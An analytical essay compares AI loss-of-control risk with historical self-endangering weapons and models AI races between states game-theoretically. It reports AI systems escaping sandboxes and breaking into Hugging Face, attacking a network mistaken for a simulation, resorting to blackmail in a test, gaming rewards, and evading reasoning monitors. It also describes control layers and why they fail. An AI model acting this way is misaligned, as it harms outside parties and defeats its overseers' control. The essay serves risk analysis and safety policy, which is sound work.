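If two independent barriers each fail once in a thousand times, warhead designers expect them to fail together only once in a million. Suppose an AI company puts a system behind two such barriers: a sandbox, which is a sealed-off computer environment, and a monitor that watches for dangerous actions. If the system tries to get out in each of a million tasks, the company should expect one escape. But if in one task in 10,000 the system finds something that defeats both barriers, the company should expect about a hundred escapes, however good each barrier looks when tested alone.

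Nuclear engineers face this problem too, since one violent crash can break two safety devices. But an AI agent, unlike a crash, can look for weak points and try something else when it fails. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts give it about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. It can also tell other agents what worked, as OpenAI's agents did.

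Anthropic found an example of a shared cause when it checked whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. One monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The same error had helped the model justify the attack. Another kind of monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

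People have long designed defenses against intelligent opponents. Banks plan for burglars, and engineers designed coded locks for nuclear weapons with thieves in mind. Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos says the Hugging Face break-in is more about containment than about attackers, and he thinks long-established security practices still decide the outcome.

The companies' accounts partly support this view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring of models' reasoning to the tests that went wrong. It estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. One OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related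 security problem in July did not grasp its significance.

However, OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. Burglary is rare partly because few people are good at it, and most of those people fear prison. An AI company may be running thousands of agents inside its own systems that are skilled at breaking through security, and it is unclear what would deter them.

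### Tests that a system can recognise

When engineers burn a warhead in a realistic fire, they learn how it would behave in a similar accident, because being tested doesn't make a warhead behave better. But AI models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

Suppose developers tempt a system to misbehave in 3,000 tests, and it never does. If the tests are realistic, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it would misbehave less than once in a thousand times. But if the system recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 results show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The developers can then say with the same confidence only that the rate is below one in a hundred, and they may not know which 300 results to count.

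In the Anthropic incidents, by contrast, models mistook a real network for part of a test. Developers therefore can't assume that a system will behave well whenever it suspects a test. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result doesn't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet.

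Regulators met a simpler version of this problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. They responded by measuring cars' emissions on the road. AI developers can similarly monitor a system at work, as OpenAI did with a model it used internally for long tasks. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that this monitoring revealed behaviour the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then replayed some of the cases with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the actions that the safeguards missed to be minor, such as an unnecessary search through colleagues' computing resources. Monitoring a system at work is a good way to find faults if people can tolerate the harm those faults do before they are discovered.

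Researchers can also read a model's reasoning or examine its internal activity. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has said that the reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from what was going on inside it.

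### A risk with no known ceiling

The calculation that ruled out igniting the atmosphere has no counterpart for AI. Researchers cannot measure any quantity in today's systems that would prove a more capable version could not escape control.

The nearest substitute is a safety case, a structured argument about the risks of an activity, backed by evidence. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models. It described full safety cases as something to work towards. But each new level of ability brings new complexity, so an argument that was sound for one model may fail for the next.

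Physics limits AI in some ways. A system needs chips and electricity, and Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. These constraints may slow a misaligned system and give people time to respond, but they do not limit the eventual harm, because the system might use existing machines or persuade people to work for it.

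The lack of a known limit on the harm from AI mainly means that nobody can dismiss the danger as confidently as Hans Bethe dismissed the idea that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. It is not evidence that the risk is high, because most earlier inventions had no known physical limit on their harm either, and nearly all of them turned out to be survivable.

### Useful abilities and dangerous ones

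Armies could give up germ weapons without losing much, because the weapons were hard to control and therefore not very useful. With AI, the same ability that makes a system useful may also make it dangerous.

Persistence is an example. The OpenAI model that needed closer monitoring could work for long periods on open-ended problems, and its mathematical work led to the disproof of a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to Tarre, OpenAI said the same persistence had given the model more opportunities to do things its users did not want. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible.

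A system that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, so companies have a commercial reason to fix it, and a strong one where customers notice the fault. But suppose a system saves a firm $50 on every task and causes $10,000 of damage once in 10,000 tasks. The damage averages $1 a task, so the firm will keep using the system. If most of the damage falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, the firm has even less reason to stop. Commercial pressure is therefore more likely to fix everyday misbehaviour than to prevent rare disasters.

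Making AI safer also involves a trade-off, as it did with nuclear weapons, where extra safety switches meant more duds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring a model's work takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work itself. That is a large overhead, but a much smaller loss than giving up the model's abilities.

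### Harm before anyone uses the system

The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of gas. A similar rule for AI would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because the main model involved was one that OpenAI had built for research and never meant to release. Models may even be most dangerous during development. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that they may not yet have finished their safety training at that stage.

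Earlier weapons also hurt people without being used in war. Anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk, and fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test poisoned islanders. But the anthrax cloud thinned as it drifted, and the fallout decayed. An AI system that escaped during training could keep acting, and might copy itself or acquire more computing power. Developing the system could then lead to the worst outcome even if nobody ever decided to use it.

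In 2026, both companies changed how they develop models. Several of the changes concern reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results.

| Time | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them as faulty |
| By July | OpenAI | Suspended, then partly restored, staff access to its long-running model |
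| August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| August | Anthropic | Disclosed that it had paused some security tests, and higher-risk training for several weeks |
| October | OpenAI | Ended internet access during training of its most advanced models |
| November | OpenAI | Described a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order |

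*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the October change to the year's incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes the November measures and covers models from early research to public release.

A fast shutdown helps only after somebody notices a problem. In July, OpenAI's agents had been running commands on Hugging Face's servers for about eight days before a security alert at OpenAI led to their discovery. The company has since required that more of its training and tests be monitored. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

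The pauses were limited, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped developing more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training.

### What retraining can fix

Developers can change what an AI system tends to do, whereas nobody could change anthrax's tendency to spread. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model was learning to game its rewards, so the company discarded three days of training, changed the faulty tasks and resumed from an earlier version. A company can also replace every copy of a model that it runs itself. The American armed services, by contrast, were still flying with some old bombs more than fifteen years after engineers had asked for better safety devices. But a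 company can't change or replace copies of a model that other people have downloaded or stolen.

Training can sometimes correct the cause of a fault. In a 2025 test with a fictional company, a Claude model resorted to blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic blamed internet writing that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. Examples of good behaviour were not enough to correct the model, but teaching it why the bad behaviour was wrong worked better.

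Anthropic also tested whether bad training could produce behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents. It trained a model on 80 sets of tasks known to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its confinement, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's publicly available models did not go as far in the same simulations. This is encouraging, because developers can remove a cause once they have identified it. But some faulty tasks still get past Anthropic's checks, and the company could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

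Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, doubt that such repairs would fix the underlying problem. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare AI with the American moon programme. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers who understood every component could trace the probable cause and change the design. AI developers train a system instead of assembling it from parts they understand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when the system misbehaves, developers retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what went wrong.

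Anthropic's experiment with the faulty tasks suggests that developers can diagnose more than this comparison implies, but they are far from the standard of Apollo. METR is still asking investigators to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the planned remedies would reliably deal with the cause.

### How real is the danger?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people would fail to control a misaligned superintelligence, and that it would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and learn from. Any disaster that serves as a warning would probably come from a much weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say they needed to build better AI for defence.

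Much of this argument depends on how quickly AI improves. If systems went from harmless to unstoppable in one step, developers would have no useful failures to study. With slower progress, they could expect more incidents like those of 2026, which did damage but left people in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that the world had met earlier warnings with "a collective shrug". OpenAI's pauses and new containment went further than that, but fell far short of the halt the two want.

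Rendall and colleagues consider the danger serious but uncertain. They repeat the argument that power and resources make almost any goal easier to reach, so AIs with very different goals might all seek both. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But such an AI might not be superintelligent, and it might fail to gain power. Experts also have no similar past events to check their judgement against. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the possible loss is large enough to justify precautions even for someone who thinks the fears are probably unfounded.

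The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical. According to Rendall and colleagues, he asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot now conceive of. He also argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet germ warfare became a real risk. Their reply shows that an unimaginable threat can be real, but not that this one is likely. Fearon's question also weakens his own argument about countermeasures, since people who cannot imagine what a superintelligence would do have little basis for confidence that their defences would hold.

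The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people who picture a superintelligent adversary confuse intelligence with power. A system's power depends largely on the access people give it. Organisations usually give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work, so one that badly misread its instructions should fail at something small first. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on familiar protections such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs rather than try to build a system with perfectly safe goals.

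The Hugging Face incident counts against part of this argument, because the agents took access that nobody had given them. But it fits much of the rest, since the damage was limited, people regained control, and OpenAI responded largely with the kinds of protection that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. One of the outside investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence, still called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one. Familiar protections work best while people can find and repair weaknesses faster than an AI system can exploit them. OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

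## When rivals race for something that may destroy its builder

Monitoring, testing and pausing all take time, and a government that thinks a rival is close behind may be unwilling to take it. Racing makes less sense, though, if the system might destroy whoever builds it first. Whether two rational governments would race anyway depends on how dangerous they think the system is to build, and how much more dangerous it becomes when both hurry.

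### Two states and three cases

Suppose two states can each build superintelligence or hold back, and each scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 1. A state scores 1 if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control, but only 0.4 if its rival does, because the rival then has the upper hand. Both score 0.8 if neither builds it, and 0 if either loses control.

Let r be the chance of losing control if one state builds alone, and s the chance if both race. The risk is higher in a race because each side has less time for safety. Each side is equally likely to win, and winning is worth 1 and losing 0.4, so a race that ends without disaster is worth 0.7 on average.

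| | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.8 | 0.4 × (1 − r) |
| Build | 1 × (1 − r) | 0.7 × (1 − s) |

Suppose r is 10 per cent and s is 30 per cent. If the rival holds back, building is worth 0.9 and holding back is worth 0.8. If the rival builds, building is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and holding back is worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Each state therefore builds whatever it expects the other to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with 0.49 when they would have had 0.8 if both had held back.

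If r rises to 30 per cent and s to 50 per cent, building alone is worth only 0.7, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. But if the rival builds, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and holding back only 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Each state does best by matching the other, which makes this a trust dilemma, or "stag hunt". In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a hare if he doubts that the other will stay at his post.

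If r stays at 30 per cent and s rises to 70 per cent, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is less than the 0.28 from holding back. Holding back is then the best choice whatever the rival does, because a second racer adds so much danger that a state would rather lose the race.

A state that holds back is still in danger if its rival builds a system that could kill everyone. When r is 30 per cent and s is 50 per cent, dropping out of the race cuts the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 30 per cent, but the state cannot cut it any further on its own. Restraint gave more protection with earlier weapons that endangered their users. An army that kept its chlorine in store was in little danger of the wind blowing the gas back, and the United States could remove the danger from its own germ weapons by destroying them.

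Fear of losing matters less than people often assume. Against a rival that holds back, building is the better choice only if 1 − r is more than 0.8, that is, if r is below 20 per cent. The 0.4 for a rival's victory does not affect this threshold. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, makes this point with a similar model. It finds a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low and a stag hunt when it is higher, however bad it would be to lose.

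But fear of losing matters a great deal once a state suspects its rival of building. If a rival's victory were worth 0 instead of 0.4, holding back against a rival that builds would be worth 0. Racing at a 70 per cent risk would be worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the state would race even at those odds.

In a trust dilemma, holding back is the better choice for a state if it is confident enough that its rival will do the same. With r at 30 per cent and s at 50 per cent, the state needs to see at least a 41 per cent chance that its rival will hold back. If r were 21 per cent, that threshold would rise to 77 per cent. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) concludes that the more dangerous a race is, the more gaps in verification the two sides can tolerate.

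### What the rivals know about each other

RAND researchers reached similar results with different assumptions. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that develop AI at either a normal or an accelerated pace until one of them achieves artificial general intelligence. The winner receives A and the loser a smaller amount, B. If only one country accelerates, the other still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for dangers such as loss of control. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if:

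(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating while its rival does not. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. Both countries then accelerate if the cost is 1, but if it is 3, each prefers to match the other. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the danger is small enough, despite the report's title.

In this model, a country never does best by holding back while its rival races, because one racing country already causes the full danger and a second adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer made disaster more likely, as it does in the example with a 70 per cent risk.

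In a repeated version of the model, countries keep choosing whether to accelerate until general intelligence arrives. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. Restraint is easier to sustain if arrival seems distant, because the profits from ordinary AI along the way then matter more than the final prize. It is hardest to sustain when both countries think the prize is close. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

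Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) studies how much safety competitors give up. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

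Their formulas give these chances of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a strong team that sees a rival just behind it has to give up some safety to stay ahead. A team without this information can only choose a level of safety that suits its average prospects. The percentages are not forecasts, because in the model no team can drop out and the team with the highest score always wins.

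In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) allow for luck in who wins a race. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. In their formula, a team ahead by 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time when it is 10.

When the model includes luck, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it is usually safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the drastic cuts to safety by rivals who learn that they are close. In highly decisive races, the kind people fear most with superintelligence, it is safer for each rival to know only its own capabilities.

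Treaties to stop such a race depend on information about what rivals are doing. A government has a reason to hold back if inspectors confirm that its rival has stopped, but it may hurry if they report that the rival is a month behind. Inspections are therefore probably safest if they establish whether a forbidden project exists and reveal as little as possible about how good its technology is.

### How safety research can raise the risk

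Suppose researchers discover a better way to control AI, which cuts r from 30 to 10 per cent and s from 50 to 30 per cent. Before the discovery, two states that trusted each other would both have held back, and neither would have risked a catastrophe. Afterwards, each does better by building, regardless of what the other does, so they race and face a 30 per cent chance of losing control.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds this effect in a more detailed model, in which states can use a technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. If rivals are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can do less good than expected, or even increase the danger, because rivals may become more willing to use them, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster.

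A safety breakthrough could weaken an agreement to hold back if fear of the technology kept the parties in it. This is not a good argument against safety research today. AI companies are already building more capable systems, and if both states are already racing, a fall in the risk from 50 to 30 per cent is a clear gain.

### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Supporters of a race to build superintelligence usually assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that these same assumptions imply the race is too dangerous to be worth running.

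A state would see a rival's project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons it might not. The state might not understand what is at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the rival would have no need to beat it. The state might not know about the project, but the project's energy use, supplies and staff would probably reveal it. Or the state might hold off because it expected to win, but it would be that confident only in a very close race, which leaves no time to spare for safety.

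The assumptions also make loss of control more dangerous. A system that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's. One state could gain a decisive lead only if AI improved too quickly for others to catch up, and that speed would leave developers the least time to adapt their safety methods. The few people in charge of such a system could also use it to take over their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Racing alone is far worse than cooperating, so neither state has a reason to race first.

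Katzke and Futerman connect the benefits of superintelligence to its dangers, but they do not establish how likely those dangers are and take no position on the chance of losing control. If a government puts that chance, r, at 10 per cent, building alone is still worth 0.9, more than the 0.8 from mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. If the danger of war added a separate 15 per cent chance of disaster, building alone would be worth 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, less than mutual restraint. The danger of a takeover at home may discourage leaders less, since they might expect to gain power themselves.

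The paper also gives an example in which a rational government builds despite the danger. The United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that its own system will escape control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers just as bad. It therefore builds. If inspections could reduce the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, it would hold back.

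### Buying safety with a lead

Some people argue for racing on safety grounds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". If the United States were a year ahead, for example, it could spend six months making its system safe and still finish first. Rendall and colleagues explain that the country would then negotiate an international safety regime from a strong position. Aschenbrenner thought a treaty without such a lead would be unstable, because a state that broke it might gain a permanent advantage within months.

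The argument is strong if the rival is certain to build. When r is 10 per cent and s is 30 per cent, two equal racers each expect 0.49. A state with a large enough lead to be sure of winning while working as carefully as if it were alone could expect 0.9. But its rival could then expect only 0.36, down from 0.49, even though catastrophe would be less likely. The rival would therefore have a strong reason to close the gap by working faster, stealing the technology or sabotaging the leader.

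Working faster could be the most dangerous response to a rival. Stafford and colleagues find that a state some way behind will cut corners if it is very hostile to the leader and capable enough to have a chance of winning. In such a race, the shared danger falls if the state that is behind catches up. A lead would therefore have to be long enough to make the rival give up, and to leave time for safety work.

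Leads in AI may not last long. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Test scores are an imperfect measure of a lead, since a small difference in score can take months to close, and those months could matter a great deal if AI begins to speed up its own development. Still, the figures are a good reason to doubt that a country can count on a year's lead.

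The leader might also be unwilling to give up any of its lead. In the 1950s, the United States kept testing nuclear weapons, although Thomas Murray thought it was far enough ahead to pause. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration, which seeks global dominance in AI, would consider a safety regime an important goal.

They also question whether China is racing towards superintelligence. They find little sign of it in China's public actions or statements, and note that the United States has itself loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. A country that raced to stay ahead might therefore create the competitor it feared. Aschenbrenner's argument gives a country that is already ahead a good reason to use its lead to work on safety, but a weaker reason to race for a larger lead.

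### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They would like officials to keep the risk close to the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton supposedly set.

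Even leaders who are not fanatics could accept such a risk. In the worked example, a state whose rival is already building at a 30 per cent risk gets 0.28 by holding back, and racing is worth more than that until s reaches 60 per cent. The state compares the danger of racing with the danger it would face anyway. If both sides reason like this, they can end up at a risk that neither would have chosen. This assumes that leaders believe the risk is real, and those who dismiss it would race more readily.

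Hendrycks and colleagues want states to threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It might then use hackers or insiders to spoil the AI's training, openly attack the power or cooling of data centres, and finally bomb the data centres themselves.

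They think this standoff is already the default because data centres are hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise a project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and insiders could still get in.

The threat of sabotage makes building alone less attractive. Suppose building alone is worth 0.9 and holding back is worth 0.8, but a successful attack would leave the builder with 0.6 because it had wasted its investment. Holding back is then better if the chance of a successful attack is above one in three. Fear of a rival is then enough to deter a builder that doesn't fear its own system. A similar fear of an enemy's response probably did more than the risk of blowback to keep poison gas in storage during the Second World War.

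The threat is also easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because a state that stops a rival's project protects itself from both the rival and a system out of control. But stopping the project might start a war with a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state taking that risk over activity that looks harmless, and they are not sure that cyberattacks alone would work. They think states would be more willing to act if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, but by then it might be too late.

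Sabotage could also make an accident more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest corrupting a model's data or its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. An owner who did not notice and carried on might end up with a system that was harder to control. A state could also mistake an ordinary commercial data centre for a threat. To reduce that danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

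Their support for inspections weakens their case against a moratorium. They object that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that nobody could verify compliance. But inspections that could tell a dangerous project from a harmless one would also help to verify a moratorium. Katzke and Futerman agree that rivals might attack a project they feared, and conclude that states should use verification to avoid a race.

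Other proposals rely less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make itself more resilient to whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because a country that broke it would lose what it gets from the other side.

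## Does the record show that states will refrain from dangerous AI?

When a weapon endangered its owner, the owner usually kept it and made it safer or handled it more carefully. For each of the main cases, the table lists who on the user's own side was at risk, whether the decision-makers knew, whether the danger changed what they did, and what else explains their actions.

| Case | Who was at risk | Did they know? | Did it change the decision? | Other explanations |
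|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas, 1939–45 | Front-line troops | Yes | A little | Fear of retaliation; gas suited fast armies badly |
| American germ weapons, 1969 | Troops, allies, perhaps everyone | Partly | Perhaps a little | Low military value; politics; nuclear weapons |
| Soviet germ weapons after 1972 | Workers, residents, perhaps everyone | Yes | Production moved but continued | Suspicion of the Americans; the programme's own interests |
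| American nuclear accidents | Crews and people living nearby | Yes | Yes, slowly: safer bombs, no more airborne alert | Missiles made alert flights less necessary; the Cold War ended |
| Soviet automatic retaliation | The whole country | Apparently | Probably: a crew kept the last step | Party and generals guarded their control |
| Nuclear winter | The whole country | Yes, but scientists disagreed | Hardly | Economic strain; Chernobyl |
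| Nuclear tests | Soldiers, islanders, people downwind | Mostly | It changed where and how they tested | Fear of falling behind |
| Igniting the atmosphere | Everyone | Yes | It led to calculations, with no known delay | Physicists found it could not happen |
| Mercenaries and slave soldiers | Often the ruler in person | Usually | Precautions, but rarely disbandment | Rulers needed soldiers and feared rivals |

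The American germ arsenal is the only modern weapon in the table that a government renounced, and danger to Americans was at most a minor reason. People who expect governments to hold back from dangerous AI can still build an argument on this history:

1. States give up weapons that they believe endanger them more than they help.
2. Leaders will come to believe this of misaligned AI.
3. States can do without such AI.
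4. They can trust their rivals to refrain too, or check that they do.

If all four premises are true, states will refrain. But if each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance that all four were true would be 24 per cent. States might also refrain for reasons outside the argument, such as fear of sabotage or anger about lost jobs, so one false premise would not prove that they will race.

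### Do states give up weapons that endanger them?

Governments have seldom concluded that a weapon they valued did more harm than good, though a government that did would almost certainly give the weapon up. The people who made these decisions were also rarely in danger themselves, and they gave little weight to harm to conscripts or islanders.

Danger to the owner changed some decisions. The United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air after the crash at Thule. Soviet designers put lead in their largest bomb to reduce the fallout, and Soviet commanders apparently left a human crew in charge of Perimeter's last step. In each case, the state gave up a practice or design feature it could spare but kept the weapon.

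In other cases, leaders cited the danger to justify decisions they had made mostly for other reasons. Nixon warned the public about global epidemics, but his officials' secret papers focused on how little use germ weapons were, and he also gave up toxins, which cannot spread. Gorbachev later said that the threat of nuclear winter had spurred him to act, but the Soviet economy also could not keep up with American weapons. Such explanations are still some evidence, because leaders justify decisions with reasons they expect people to accept. Nixon evidently thought that many Americans would see uncontrollability as a good reason to give up a weapon.

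The table mostly contains weapons that somebody built, which is a fair objection to drawing conclusions from it. If governments quickly rejected other ideas as too dangerous, they probably left few records of them. Everyone to whom Herman Kahn described his doomsday machine rejected it, apart from some scientists and engineers. Leaders may also have more reason to refrain from building misaligned AI, because it might kill them, which fallout in Utah would not have done.

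The record of weapons that endanger their own users is probably the best support for the premise that states will refrain from dangerous AI, but that support is limited. Kahn's Doomsday Machine had no use except deterrence, so rejecting it required no sacrifice. Rulers also usually kept their guards, even when those guards might murder them.

### Will leaders believe the danger?

Governments have responded faster to harm that people could see than to harm that experts forecast. The United States ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash. Sandia's engineers were warning by 1974 about what a fire might do to older bombs, but the Pentagon did not take the most dangerous of those bombs off alert until 1990. In 1947, Frederick Reines warned about fallout from tower tests, but the public outcry came seven years later, when fallout sickened a Japanese fishing crew.

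If people permanently lost control of a superintelligence, the visible harm would come too late to change anyone's mind, but smaller incidents might change minds earlier. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had been a leading supporter of rapid AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

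Altman's own company had caused the break-in, and politicians have had no comparable shock. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless they have concrete evidence. They also worry that governments and companies will become complacent if early systems seem well behaved.

The atomic bomb is a hard case for the view that visible harm is enough to make states refrain from a dangerous technology, because the whole world saw what it did to Hiroshima. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall studied why governments nevertheless adopted the bomb and never got rid of it. "Macrosecuritisation" means treating something as an emergency that threatens a very large group, such as all of humanity. Rendall's summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, gives two main reasons why macrosecuritisation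 of the bomb failed.

States failed to bring atomic weapons under international control partly because people disagreed about the threat when it would have been easiest to act. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, or even a world government. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, too many arrangements depended on the bomb for governments to remove it easily. This illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a new technology become clear only after it has become hard to change.

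The other reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer, but far worse when they happen. Suppose deterrence has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. The risk is about 4 per cent over a president's four-year term and about 63 per cent over a century. Present leaders get most of the benefit and leave much of the danger to later generations, who can reason the same way.

Rendall calls the neglect of rare disasters the "tragedy of the uncommons". In surveys, many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Some saw it as a problem for the distant future, or one they could do nothing about.

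Nuclear weapons would endanger their users mostly through retaliation, so they are only a partial example of a weapon that endangers its owner, but their history is still good evidence of how leaders treat a danger to everyone. Hiroshima may have made agreement harder, because the bombing harmed an enemy and showed how powerful the bomb was. A serious AI accident that harmed the developer would be a clearer warning.

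Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, offers a different explanation: nuclear powers keep their weapons because having them is part of their national identity. If this is right, leaders could fully accept that a weapon endangers their country and still refuse to give it up. Countries have had little time to build their identities around advanced AI, but President Trump has already declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

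### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. As the blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking for a way to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

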